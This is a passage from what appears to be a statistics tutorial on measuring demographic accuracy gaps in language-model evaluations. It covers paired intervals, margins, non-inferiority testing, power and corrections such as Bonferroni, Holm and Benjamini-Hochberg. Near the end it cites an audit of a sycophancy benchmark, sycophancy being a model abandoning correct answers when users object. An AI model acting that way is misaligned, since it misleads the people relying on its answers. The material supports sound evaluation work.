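| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |
| Real conversation history | 9 of 24 |
| Explicit statement in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

An evaluator who used only names would have reported almost no differences between groups, while one who used only explicit statements would have reported differences nearly everywhere. On two data sets, explicit statements also reversed the pattern usually found for Black and White users with conversation histories.

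The exact counts may be unreliable. The test pooled all valid responses from all seven models as separate observations, including the three answers to each prompt, which makes differences too easy to find. It also didn't account for every persona getting the same questions, which makes differences too hard to find. But it treated all six kinds of cue the same way, so the test alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 1 and 20.

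To make a claim about the group, the evaluator has to treat the descriptions as a sample. Messing does this for prompt wordings with a mixed model, a regression that estimates separate variances for questions and wordings. A simplified version for a shift is

variance of the shift = (variance between wordings) / V + (variance from questions) / n

where V is the number of wordings. With one description, V is 1 and the wording term stays the same size however many questions the evaluator adds. Suppose the true shift for different descriptions of group A varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points:

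| Descriptions | Questions | Standard error from questions | Standard error from wordings | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.98 | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.31 | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 1.09 |

An interval based only on the questions would contain the group's average shift about 72% of the time with 1,000 questions and about 31% with 10,000, because adding questions narrows it around the shift for one description. Messing found the same pattern with models that judge which of two chatbot answers is better. Intervals from a single judge and wording had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons but only 78% coverage with 2,000.

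The wording effect is sometimes small. In Messing's data, four wordings of the MMLU instructions gave accuracies from 83.9% to 85.3%. That range matters little when comparing a weak model with a strong one, but it is larger than group D's whole shift. Descriptions of people can also differ more than instructions do.

With ten or more descriptions, each run on every question, the calculation takes three steps:

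1. Average each question's difference over all the descriptions and bootstrap the questions. This gives the standard error from questions.
2. Compute a separate shift for each description, take the standard deviation of those shifts, and divide it by √V. This gives the standard error from wordings.
3. Square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root.

The result is slightly too large because some of the noise in the answers is counted in both parts. With ten descriptions, the multiplier for a 95% interval should be about 2.26 instead of 1.96, since ten shifts give only a rough estimate of the spread. A bootstrap that redraws descriptions as well as questions also works when there are several dozen descriptions. With three or four, it fails for the same reason as Qiu's repository bootstrap, and the evaluator should just report the shift for each description.

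Running ten descriptions on all 1,000 questions takes ten times as many model calls as running one. Writing 50 descriptions and giving each a random 20 of the questions takes the same number of calls as running one description on all 1,000. The wording part of the standard error then falls to 1.5/√50, or 0.2 points, and the combined standard error is about 1.0. Each description and its 20 questions form a cluster, and the bootstrap resamples the 50 clusters. However, 20 questions are too few to show which descriptions lower accuracy.

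The 50 descriptions have to be written independently. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of how to measure social bias, makes 54 versions of each prompt by combining three headers, three instructions, three footers and two orders. These cover the combinations well but contain only three independently written instructions, so they provide little evidence about how a fourth would perform. Fifty descriptions made by swapping hobbies in one template have the same limitation.

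Averaging also makes sense only over interchangeable descriptions. Stating one's age is different from having a name typical of that age, and Weeber and colleagues' results suggest that models respond to them differently. An evaluator who tests both should compute a separate interval for each kind of cue, using several wordings for each.

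## Deciding whether one group's decline is real

Suppose the evaluator had planned from the start to test only one group. (Testing all twelve also takes a correction for the number of comparisons.) Any of these four could be the group named in advance:

| Group | Lost | Gained | Shift | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | −2.4 | 0.98 | −4.3 to −0.5 |
| B | 75 | 30 | −4.5 | 1.01 | −6.5 to −2.5 |
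| C | 48 | 44 | −0.4 | 0.96 | −2.3 to +1.5 |
| D | 52 | 40 | −1.2 | 0.96 | −3.1 to +0.7 |

### What excluding zero establishes

The intervals for groups A and B exclude zero, so shifts this large would be rare if the groups' descriptions had no effect on accuracy over the whole pool of questions. "Rare" usually means a p-value below 0.05. Bowyer and colleagues point out that an interval running 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate excludes zero exactly when the matching two-sided test gives a p-value below that threshold. Group A's shift is 2.46 standard errors below zero (p = 0.014), and group B's is 4.4 below (p ≈ 0.00001). The exact McNemar test gives group A a p-value of about 0.02, so with 96 discordant questions the choice of test doesn't change the conclusion.

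A two-sided test detects shifts in either direction. If a group's true shift is zero, about 5% of 95% confidence intervals exclude zero by chance, but half of those lie above zero and look like improvements. The evaluator therefore finds a false decline about 2.5% of the time.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler et al., 2026) instead uses a one-sided exact McNemar test to check whether a model modified to run more efficiently is less accurate than the original. This test puts the whole 5% error rate on the side of declines. In the invented example, that would reduce the drop needed to report a decline from about 1.9 points to 1.6 and double the rate of false declines. The two-sided interval is the better default here because descriptions of users can raise accuracy as well as lower it, and a public claim that a model serves a group worse should meet the stricter standard.

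The 2.5% is the error rate when there is no real decline. The chance that a finding is false also depends on how common real declines are. Suppose 1,000 evaluators each test one group, and 50 of those groups have a true decline of 2.7 points, which evaluators detect 80% of the time with a benchmark like this one. The evaluators find 40 real declines and about 24 false ones, so more than a third of the findings are wrong. If 500 of the groups have a true decline, only about 3% of the findings are wrong.

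A small p-value also doesn't show that the description caused the decline. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that it tests every assumption behind the calculation at once. If the provider updated the model between the baseline run and group A's run, or if the evaluator chose the scoring rule after seeing the answers, the interval could exclude zero even if the description had no effect. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found these misreadings even among people with advanced statistical training.

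### Whether a real decline is large enough to matter

With enough questions, the confidence interval for almost any shift in accuracy excludes zero. If about 10% of questions are discordant, as in the example, the interval for a decline of only 0.3 points, or three extra wrong answers per thousand, would exclude zero on a benchmark of 50,000 questions. The evaluator therefore also compares the decline with the margin set in the plan, which in the example is 2 points, or one extra wrong answer per 50 questions.

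Group B's whole interval lies below the margin of −2, so its decline is real and larger than the margin. Group B's shift is as many standard errors from the margin as group A's is from zero. Group A's interval contains −2, and its decline could be as small as half a point. Its estimate of −2.4 is beyond the margin, but the estimate is too noisy to show that the true decline exceeds 2 points.

Some studies apply the margin to the estimate. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of whether the order of the answer options affects a model's choices, requires a p-value below 0.01 and a minimum practical effect of 5 points, both fixed before its main results. This is a sensible filter against trivial findings and much better than no margin. But a group can pass a rule like this even if its true decline is much smaller than the margin.

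Drug regulators often have to choose a margin to decide whether a new drug is acceptably close to an existing one. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Choice of the Non-Inferiority Margin* (2005) states that a small study does not justify a wider margin, since the size of an important difference doesn't depend on how many people took part. It also rejects margins defined as a fraction of the standard deviation, which measures how hard a difference is to detect, not how much it matters. A benchmark's margin should depend on how much a wrong answer harms the user, so a two-point drop may be tolerable on trivia but far too large on questions about drug doses.

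Zero decline for a disadvantaged group is a reasonable goal for developers, but no evaluator can verify it, so the margin should be above zero. The EMA similarly notes that ruling out every degree of inferiority in a drug would take an infinitely large experiment.

### An interval that includes zero does not show equal accuracy

Group C's shift is −0.4 points, with a p-value of 0.68. The description may still have made a difference, because the data fit many other shifts at least as well as zero. A true shift of −0.8 fits equally well, since it is as far from the estimate as zero is, and any shift between the two fits better. The 95% interval extends to −2.3, which is beyond the margin.

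Medical researchers have often mistaken a test's failure to find a difference for evidence that two treatments are equivalent. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* describes a review of 88 studies from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments, 67% of which made this mistake. Evaluators of language models do something similar. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none had stated an equivalence margin in advance.

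To show that a decline is smaller than the margin, the evaluator can use a non-inferiority test. The null hypothesis is that the true shift is −2 or worse, and the evaluator rejects it if the lower end of the interval is above −2. Only the lower end matters, so a 90% interval, which leaves 5% on each side, gives a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a group whose true shift is exactly −2.

Group C's 90% interval is −0.4 ± 1.645 × 0.96, which runs from −1.98 to +1.18. Group C passes because the lower end is just above −2, but one more lost question would move that end to −2.09. A percentile bootstrap doesn't settle whether group C passes, because its endpoints move in steps of 0.1 and the lower one is −2.0.

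The result for group C also depends on the choice of interval. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* attributes the 90% interval to CONSORT, the reporting standard for clinical trials. The EMA and, in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration use the stricter two-sided 95% interval, which gives a 2.5% error rate. Wrongly claiming that a model treats a group acceptably can do as much harm as wrongly claiming that it doesn't, so the evaluator should use the 95% interval for both claims. Group C's 95% interval reaches −2.3, so the group would fail that standard and its result is inconclusive.

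The number of questions needed for this kind of claim depends on how many answers change. Singh gives a formula:

questions needed = ( (1.645 + 0.842) × √(share of discordant questions) / margin )²

The 1.645 comes from the 90% interval and the 0.842 from the target of an 80% chance of success. With 9.2% of questions discordant and a margin of 0.02 (2 points), the required number of questions is about 1,400 if the true shift is zero. Halving the margin would quadruple that number. If the true shift is −0.4 points, it is only 1.6 points from the margin, and the required number rises to about 2,200.

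Singh's example compares two methods of compressing the same model on 1,000 maths questions. Their accuracies differed by only 0.58 points, but 9.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. By the formula, showing that the methods are within 2 points of each other would take 2,730 questions. That is an underestimate, because an equivalence claim has to rule out a difference that large in both directions. With 2,730 questions, there is an 80% chance of ruling out a difference in either direction separately, but only about a 60% chance of ruling out both.

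A group can also be non-inferior and still have declined. A group with a shift of −1.0 on 10,000 questions might have an interval from −1.6 to −0.4, which excludes both zero and the margin of −2, so the decline is real but smaller than the margin. The FDA's guidance includes a similar case, in which a drug is worse than the control but still meets the non-inferiority standard. The EMA adds that anyone who finds such a result unacceptable has chosen the wrong margin.

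### Overlapping intervals

Evaluators often plot each accuracy with its own interval and check whether the intervals overlap. The baseline's interval is 77.5% to 82.5% and group A's is 75.0% to 80.2%. They overlap by nearly 3 points, yet the interval for the shift excludes zero.

Requiring that two groups' confidence intervals not overlap is too strict a test of whether their accuracies differ, even when the groups answer different questions. The intervals don't overlap only if the gap between the accuracies exceeds 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂). The difference is significant if the gap exceeds 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is always smaller. Greenland and colleagues give the example of two intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, that overlap although the difference between the estimates has a p-value of 0.03. Pairing makes the test even stricter, because it narrows the interval for the difference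 but not the separate intervals.

| Method | Decline needed for group A |
|---|---|
| No overlap between the two intervals | 5.1 points |
| Unpaired interval for the shift excludes zero | 3.6 points |
| Paired interval for the shift excludes zero | 1.9 points |

Group B would also fail the overlap check. Its accuracy interval, 72.8% to 78.2%, overlaps the baseline's, even though its shift is more than four standard errors below zero.

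Greenland and colleagues offer two shortcuts that work for independent estimates. If the 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant, and if one interval contains the other group's estimate, the difference is not. The second shortcut can fail when the estimates are paired. Group A's interval contains the baseline accuracy of 80.0%, but its shift is still significant. A chart for a paired comparison should therefore plot the shifts and their intervals, with a line at zero.

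### Group A declined and group D didn't

Another common mistake is to conclude from the first table that the model treats group A worse than group D, because A's interval excludes zero and D's doesn't. Gelman and Stern (2006) named this error in their title, *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*. Gelman (2005) explained it with two experiments whose estimated effects were 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the effect of 25 is significant, but the difference of 15 has a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1, so the evidence that the two effects differ is weak.

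Two results can be similar even when their p-values fall well on either side of 0.05. Gelman's blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) shows that results with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005 are only 1.53 standard errors apart, before allowing for the noise in both. Groups A and D, with p-values of 0.014 and 0.21, are even closer.

The same error can make two identical results appear to conflict. If a description lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on both a 250-question subset and the full benchmark, with the same share of discordant questions in each, the subset's interval would include zero and the full benchmark's would exclude it. The intervals would differ only because the subset has fewer questions.

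To find out whether the model serves group A worse than group D, the evaluator has to compare the two groups directly. The model answered the same questions for both groups, so the evaluator subtracts group D's score from group A's on each question and bootstraps the differences, and the baseline cancels out. Group A has 12 fewer right answers than group D, a difference of −1.2 points. The interval for this difference would exclude zero only if one run was right and the other wrong on fewer than 38 questions. Each run differs from the baseline in this way on more than 90 questions, so this is possible only if the two group descriptions change mostly the same answers. If the two runs differ from each other on about 92 questions, the interval is −3.1 to +0.7 points, which is compatible with no difference.

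### How small a decline the benchmark can detect

Power is the chance that a study detects a real effect. An evaluator should calculate it before running the benchmark, because the most common reason an interval includes zero is too few questions.

Suppose the true shift is −δ. Estimates from repeated studies scatter around −δ, and an estimate excludes zero if it is more than 1.96 standard errors below zero. Eighty percent of the estimates fall below that line when −δ is a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The smallest shift the study detects 80% of the time is therefore about 2.8 standard errors. Miller turns this into a formula for the number of questions, which in the notation used for repeated runs is

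n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (B + W/K) / δ²

with B for the questions, W for inconsistent answers and K for the number of runs, as before. With one run, B + W is approximately the share of discordant questions. For group A that is 0.096, so 1,000 questions can detect a shift of 2.7 points 80% of the time. Detecting a shift of 1 point takes about 7,500 questions. If the questions came in sets of five with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect of 1.8 would raise that to about 13,500.

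Running each version more times also lowers the smallest detectable difference, but only to a point. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run of each version to ten lowers it from 13.2 points to 7.5. If B and W were equal in the invented example, ten runs would lower it from 2.7 points to about 2.0, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 1.9.

Before running the evaluation, the evaluator has to guess the share of discordant questions from a pilot or earlier comparisons. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, recommend writing the guess into the plan. They compared four models before and after compression on samples of 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. If 10% of questions were discordant, the smallest detectable difference would be 4.0 points, which is larger than all 16 differences they observed. If 5% were discordant,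 it would be 2.8 points, which is smaller than their largest difference, 3.2 points. They hadn't kept the results for individual questions, so they couldn't tell which share was closer to the truth.

Two comparisons on the same benchmark can therefore differ in power. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, found that one method's 3.0-point gain was more informative than another's 3.5-point gain because the first method changed far fewer answers. It also warns against treating the smallest detectable effect as a hard limit. Studies can detect smaller effects, but they do so less than 80% of the time.

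Power can also help in interpreting a null result, but after the run the confidence interval is the better tool. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how stored memories change when different models read them, found a difference of 0.009 on its main measure with 172 test cases. The smallest difference it could reliably detect was about 0.033. The paper correctly concludes that its data can't separate no effect from an effect too small to detect, and that doing so would take 10 to 15 times as many cases. Its interval, −0.014 to +0.033, already supports that conclusion. Greenland and colleagues point out that power calculated from the observed result is only another form of the p-value and adds nothing to it.

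### Why significant declines look too large

When power is low, chance has exaggerated most of the declines whose confidence intervals exclude zero. With a standard error of 0.97 points, an estimate must be −1.9 points or lower for its 95% interval to exclude zero. If the true shift is −1.0 points, every significant decline is therefore at least 1.9 times the true size.

| True shift | Chance of finding a decline | Average estimate when found |
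|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 7% | −2.3 |
| −1.0 | 18% | −2.4 |
| −2.0 | 54% | −2.7 |
| −2.7 | 80% | −3.0 |
| −4.0 | 98% | −4.0 |

Group A's estimate of −2.4 could come from a true shift of −2.4 or from one of only −1.0, because when a benchmark of this size detects a true shift of −1.0, the estimate averages −2.4. One study isn't enough to distinguish these cases, and the interval, which extends to −0.5, includes both.

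In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call this exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error and a significant result in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. Type S errors are rare here unless the true shift is tiny. If the true shift is −0.5, about 8% of the intervals that exclude zero lie above zero, and if it is −1.0, fewer than 1% do.

Gelman and Carlin recommend calculating both errors before and after collecting data. The calculation needs a plausible true effect from outside the study, and they call this the largest challenge. Lakens (2025), in a critical reply, reports that Gelman has said he would not use the method in practice. The table above has the same limitation, since nobody knows which row applies to group A. It still shows the risk of planning a follow-up study on the assumption that the true shift is −2.4. If the true shift is −1.0, a second study of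 the same size would find a decline only 18% of the time.

### A procedure for one group

1. **Plan.** Before the run, write down the group, the baseline, the margin and the expected share of discordant questions, and calculate the smallest detectable shift. If it is larger than the margin, use more questions. The invented benchmark falls short here, because it can detect 2.7 points and the margin is 2. Detecting 2 points would take about 1,900 questions.
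2. **Compute.** Bootstrap the per-question differences, resampling whole clusters if there are any. With fewer than 25 discordant questions, use an exact test with a score interval or a Bayesian interval.
3. **Compare the 95% interval with zero and with the margin.** There are five possible results:

| 95% interval | Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely below −2 | Real decline, larger than the margin | Group B |
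| Entirely below zero, but contains −2 | Real decline, possibly smaller than the margin | Group A |
| Entirely between −2 and zero | Real decline, smaller than the margin | −1.6 to −0.4 |
| Contains zero, but entirely above −2 | No decline as large as the margin | −1.2 to +0.8 |
| Contains both −2 and zero | Inconclusive | Groups C and D |

4. **Replicate.** If the interval excludes zero, test the same description on new questions before making a public claim.

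Confirming that a decline exceeds the margin is much harder than confirming that it exists. With 1,000 questions, the true decline must be nearly 5 points to give an 80% chance that the whole interval falls below −2. Chance may well have contributed to Group B's result, so even its decline needs replicating.

The new questions should come from the same pool, with the same scoring and the same plan. An evaluator with a large benchmark can set aside half of it at the start to supply them. Rerunning the old questions tests only whether the model answers consistently. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) fixed its main comparisons in writing before running them and repeated eight of its tests. Every new rate fell inside the interval from the original run. That is reassuring about noise between runs, but each test had only 18 or 20 items,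 and they were the same both times. In one test, Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items at first and 8 in the retest, but it changed its verdict on 7 of the 18. The interval for 9 out of 18 is about 29% to 71%, so it would have contained almost any plausible retest.

A single failed replication isn't strong evidence against a decline. If the decline is real and two studies each have 80% power, both detect it only 64% of the time, and exactly one detects it 32% of the time. The second study should therefore be larger than the first, and the evaluator should call the results contradictory only if the two shifts differ by more than their combined noise.

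The new questions give a better estimate of the decline's size. The evaluator ran the second study because the first study's interval excluded zero, so the first estimate is probably exaggerated, and averaging the two would keep part of the exaggeration. If group A's shift on 1,900 new questions were −1.0 points with an interval from −2.4 to +0.4, the best estimate of the decline would be about 1 point, but the new questions alone would not confirm that there is a decline.

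## Comparing many groups at once

The evaluator in the invented example planned to test all twelve descriptions, but the procedure for one group doesn't account for multiple comparisons. A description with no effect still has a 5% chance of a false alarm, meaning its interval excludes zero by luck. If the twelve comparisons are independent and there are no true shifts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. For false declines alone, at 2.5% each, it is 1 − 0.975¹², or 26%.

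The twelve p-values, from smallest to largest, are 0.00001 (group B), 0.003, 0.009, 0.014 (group A), 0.034, 0.09, 0.21 (group D), 0.28, 0.40, 0.55, 0.68 (group C) and 0.92. Five are below 0.05. If there were no true shifts, twelve tests would produce 0.6 false alarms on average, so some of the five shifts are very probably real. But we can't tell which ones from the uncorrected p-values, and a report that named all five groups could easily be wrong about one of them.

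### How a shared baseline links the comparisons

The twelve comparisons are not independent, because the evaluator subtracts the same baseline run's accuracy from every group's accuracy. If the baseline is one point too high by chance, all twelve shifts are one point too low, and several groups may seem to decline together. A baseline that is too low hides real declines and makes harmless descriptions look helpful.

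The strength of the link depends on how much the groups differ from one another. Subtracting group D's shift from group A's cancels the baseline, so

variance of (A − D) = variance of A's shift + variance of D's shift − 2 × their covariance

Suppose, as before, that the runs for groups A and D differ on about 92 questions, roughly the number on which each differs from the baseline. The variances of the two shifts and of the difference between them are then about equal, so the covariance is half a variance and the correlation between the shifts is about 0.5. If the descriptions mostly changed the same answers, the correlation would be higher.

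With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of groups and no true shifts, the false alarms follow a different pattern:

| | Independent comparisons | Shared baseline |
|---|---|---|
| At least one false alarm | 46% | 32% |
| At least one false decline | 26% | 16% |
| Two or more false alarms | 12% | 13% |
| Four or more false alarms | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Average number of false alarms | 0.6 | 0.6 |

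The average number of false alarms doesn't change, but they bunch together, so most studies have none and a few have many. *The use of complex clinical trials*, a review of how regulators treat trials with several treatments, describes the same pattern when the treatments share one control group. Five findings are therefore weaker evidence of a widespread problem than they would be if each group had its own baseline.

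About half of the variance in each measured shift comes from error shared by all twelve groups. This shared error has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and in roughly one study in 44 it lowers every measured shift by 1.4 points or more. When it lowers them by 1.4 points, a group with no true shift has a 22% chance of showing a significant decline. If none of the twelve groups had a true shift, between two and three would show a significant decline on average.

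Part of the error shared by all twelve comparisons comes from randomness in the baseline's answers, which the evaluator can reduce by running the baseline several times and averaging. An extra baseline run improves every comparison, so it helps more than an extra run of any single group. The rest of the shared error comes from which questions the benchmark happens to include. It may, for example, include unusually many on which any added text misleads the model, and only a larger benchmark can reduce this error.

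Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, measured the effect of this kind of correlation by simulating four models with the same true accuracy answering the same 400 questions. All six pairs were compared in each of 2,000 simulations. Without a correction, at least one pair seemed to differ in 19.2% of them. This is lower than the 26.5% expected for independent tests because the comparisons overlap, with each model appearing in three of the six pairs, but it is still almost four times the intended 5%. The Bonferroni correction reduced the rate to 4.2%.

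### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. With twelve comparisons, a difference counts as a finding only if its p-value is below 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the twelve separate chances, which is 5%. This holds however strongly the comparisons are correlated.

The matching intervals each have a confidence level of 99.58%, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.87. These intervals are simultaneous, meaning that all twelve contain their true values together in at least 95% of studies. Group A's interval becomes −5.2 to +0.4, which now includes zero. Group B's becomes −7.4 to −1.6, which still excludes zero but no longer lies entirely below the margin of −2. After allowing for the other eleven groups, the evaluator can still conclude that group B's accuracy declined,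 but not that the decline is larger than the margin.

A percentile bootstrap needs more redraws for these intervals because each tail holds 0.21% of the redraws instead of 2.5%. With 10,000 redraws, only 21 fall beyond each endpoint, and Group A's endpoints have a typical random error of about 0.07 points, compared with 0.03 for the ordinary interval. Using 100,000 redraws cuts the error to about 0.02.

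Resampled p-values have a similar limit, as Chandrahas points out. With 199 random patterns, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200, or 0.005. That is above the Bonferroni threshold, so no group's decline could be significant, however large.

Holm's 1979 procedure keeps the same 5% guarantee and is never stricter than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, the next with 0.05/10 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. The thresholds can loosen safely because Bonferroni only has to cover the groups with no true shift. Suppose nine groups have no true shift and three do. Before its first false positive, the procedure can have passed only the three groups with real shifts, so the threshold at that point is at most 0.05/9. The chance that any of the nine groups without a shift has a p-value below that is at most 5%.

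| p-value | Holm's threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 (group B) | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 0.003 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
| 0.014 (group A) | 0.0056 | 0.0167 |
| 0.034 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 |
| 0.09 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 |

Holm's procedure finds two shifts, group B's and the one with a p-value of 0.003. Bonferroni finds the same two here, but if the second-smallest p-value were 0.0044, only Holm's procedure would find that shift. Bonferroni's remaining advantage is its simple confidence intervals.

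Software usually reports Holm's result as adjusted p-values, which the evaluator compares with 0.05. The smallest p-value is multiplied by 12, the next by 11, and so on, and no adjusted value may be smaller than the one before it. Group A's is 0.014 × 9, or 0.126. The second rule can give different comparisons the same adjusted value. In the reanalysis of nine published models, Chandrahas corrected for all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant, and all three had an adjusted p-value of 0.065, although the gaps were 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points. Adjusted p-values are therefore better for deciding which comparisons pass than for ranking how strong the evidence is.

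### Benjamini-Hochberg and intervals for selected groups

Holm and Bonferroni limit the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the findings. With 12 p-values, the evaluator sorts them from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/12, the second with 0.05 × 2/12, and so on. The evaluator then finds the last p-value below its threshold and declares a difference for that group and every group before it.

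In the example, the largest p-value that meets its threshold is group A's, at 0.014 against a threshold of 0.0167. Four shifts are therefore significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, compared with five without correction and two under Holm's procedure.

The 5% is an average over repeated studies, counting a study with no findings as having no false ones. It doesn't mean each of the four findings has a 95% chance of being real. With a shared baseline, the average combines many studies with no false findings and a few with several. The guarantee holds for independent tests and approximately for tests whose errors tend to occur together, as they do here. A stricter version that allows for any dependence between tests would keep only the finding for group B.

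The Benjamini-Hochberg correction can also remove most of the findings in a large study. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, tested how 60 combinations of prompt edit and task type related to accuracy. Eleven had p-values below 0.05, compared with an average of three expected from chance alone. Only two survived the correction, and one of those was an improvement. Gong and Wen call these two confirmatory and treat the other patterns as ideas to test later.

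An evaluator who picks groups by their p-values also needs different intervals for those groups, because significant estimates tend to be exaggerated and the usual 95% intervals around them miss the true value more than 5% of the time. For a group with a true shift of −0.5 points, about 40% of the intervals that exclude zero also miss −0.5.

Benjamini and Yekutieli's method, from 2005, widens the intervals according to how many groups the evaluator selected. If Benjamini-Hochberg selects R of m groups, each selected group gets an interval with confidence level

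1 − 0.05 × R/m

With four of twelve groups selected, the confidence level is 98.3% and the multiplier is 2.39. Group A's interval is −4.7 to −0.1 and group B's is −6.9 to −2.1. On average over repeated studies, at most 5% of the selected intervals miss their true values. Every group selected by the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has an interval that excludes zero. The intervals are narrower than Bonferroni's because the method allows a few misses among many selected groups.

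### The max-t bootstrap

The Bonferroni correction allows for the worst case of dependence among the comparisons. The evaluator has the answers to every question under all thirteen versions of the prompt, and can resample them to estimate how large the most extreme of the twelve results tends to be by chance. Westfall and Young described resampling methods of this kind in a 1993 book. This approach is usually called max-t, after the largest t, where t is a shift divided by its standard error.

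1. Compute each group's observed shift and standard error.
2. Draw 1,000 questions with replacement, and use the same questions for all twelve groups and the baseline.
3. For each group, subtract the observed shift from the redrawn shift and divide by the standard error.
4. Keep only the largest of the twelve results, ignoring signs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 10,000 times and find the 95th percentile of the values kept. This is the critical value c.
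6. Give each group the interval from its shift minus c standard errors to its shift plus c standard errors.

```
for r from 1 to 10000:
    picks = n random whole numbers from 1 to n, repeats allowed
    for each group g:
        t[g] = (100 * mean(diff[g][picks]) - shift[g]) / se[g]
    biggest[r] = largest absolute value of t[g] over all groups

c = 95th percentile of biggest
```

Subtracting the observed shift in step 3 centres the redraws on zero, so they show the variation due to chance alone. Using the same questions for every group in step 2 preserves the correlation that the shared baseline creates. With separate draws, that correlation would be lost and c would be close to Bonferroni's 2.87. With 10,000 redraws, 500 of the values kept are above c, so c is much more stable than a Bonferroni endpoint that depends on 21 redraws.

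Dunnett's test (1955) serves the same purpose but uses a formula. Dunnett designed it for experiments that compare several treatments with one control, and it assumes normally distributed errors and a known correlation. For twelve groups and a correlation of 0.5, the critical value is about 2.77, and the max-t bootstrap gives nearly the same value on data like these.

| Method | Multiplier | Group A | Group B |
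|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1.96 | −4.3 to −0.5 | −6.5 to −2.5 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli, four selected groups | 2.39 | −4.7 to −0.1 | −6.9 to −2.1 |
| Max-t or Dunnett | 2.77 | −5.1 to +0.3 | −7.3 to −1.7 |
| Bonferroni | 2.87 | −5.2 to +0.4 | −7.4 to −1.6 |

The intervals are only about 3% narrower than Bonferroni's, so an evaluator who has only the p-values and standard errors loses little by using Bonferroni. The difference in width depends on the correlation. At 0.9, which could arise if every description changed nearly the same answers, the critical value would be about 2.4. Small errors in the correlation have little effect on the critical value. *Designs for adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* gives an example with two comparisons in which revising the correlation from 0.286 to 0.317 changed the critical value from 2.2295 to 2.2277.

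The redraws also give adjusted p-values. Group A's shift is 2.46 standard errors from zero. If no group had a real shift, the largest of the twelve shifts would be at least that far from zero about 11% of the time. Group A's adjusted p-value is therefore about 0.11, compared with 0.17 from Bonferroni.

Romano and Wolf's 2005 version works in steps, as Holm's procedure does. Group B (4.4 standard errors) and the group with a p-value of 0.003 (2.97 standard errors) both exceed the critical value of 2.77. The evaluator removes them and recomputes the critical value for the remaining ten groups, which gives about 2.72. The largest remaining result is 2.61, so the procedure stops with the same two findings as Holm's.

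*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared eleven ways of handling p-values in simulated evaluations, including no correction. For right-or-wrong scores, Bonferroni detected the best version 21.0% of the time, Holm's procedure 21.9% and Romano and Wolf's 22.8%. All three kept the family-wise error rate below 5% on average. The differences are small because power depends mostly on the number of questions.

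The max-t bootstrap can fail badly when few answers change. Arawjo also tested four kinds of simultaneous interval and found that, in settings with right-or-wrong scores and real differences between versions, all the max-t intervals in a set were correct together 86% of the time on average, but only 3% of the time in the worst setting. The percentile interval is unreliable for the same reason when only a handful of questions are discordant. Arawjo recommends Romano and Wolf's procedure only with at least 30 questions and at least five of the rarer outcome in every group, and otherwise recommends a procedure by Shaffer, which reduces to Holm's when every comparison is with the same baseline.

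For fewer than 100 questions, Arawjo recommends taking an interval method that works well on small samples and widening its intervals with the Šidák correction, which is very close to Bonferroni. If any of the twelve groups had fewer than about 25 discordant questions, the evaluator should use exact p-values with Holm's procedure for all twelve.

### What counts as the family

A family is the set of comparisons over which the evaluator counts false alarms together. Changing the family can change a result even when the data stay the same. In the example, group A fails Holm's procedure in the family of twelve. If the plan had listed only groups A to D, group A would have passed, because its p-value of 0.014 would be the second smallest of four and below its threshold of 0.05/3, or 0.0167. If the evaluator had also tested a second model on the same twelve groups and found no significant differences,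 only group B would pass in the family of 24, because the second-smallest p-value, 0.003, is above its threshold of 0.05/23, or 0.0022.

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, show this on real results. They audited a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give up a correct answer when a user objects. One finding was that moving a formatting instruction to a different part of the conversation had opposite effects on two models, with a p-value of 0.0059. They applied Holm's procedure to three possible families:

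| Family | Threshold for this result | Survives |
|---|---|---|
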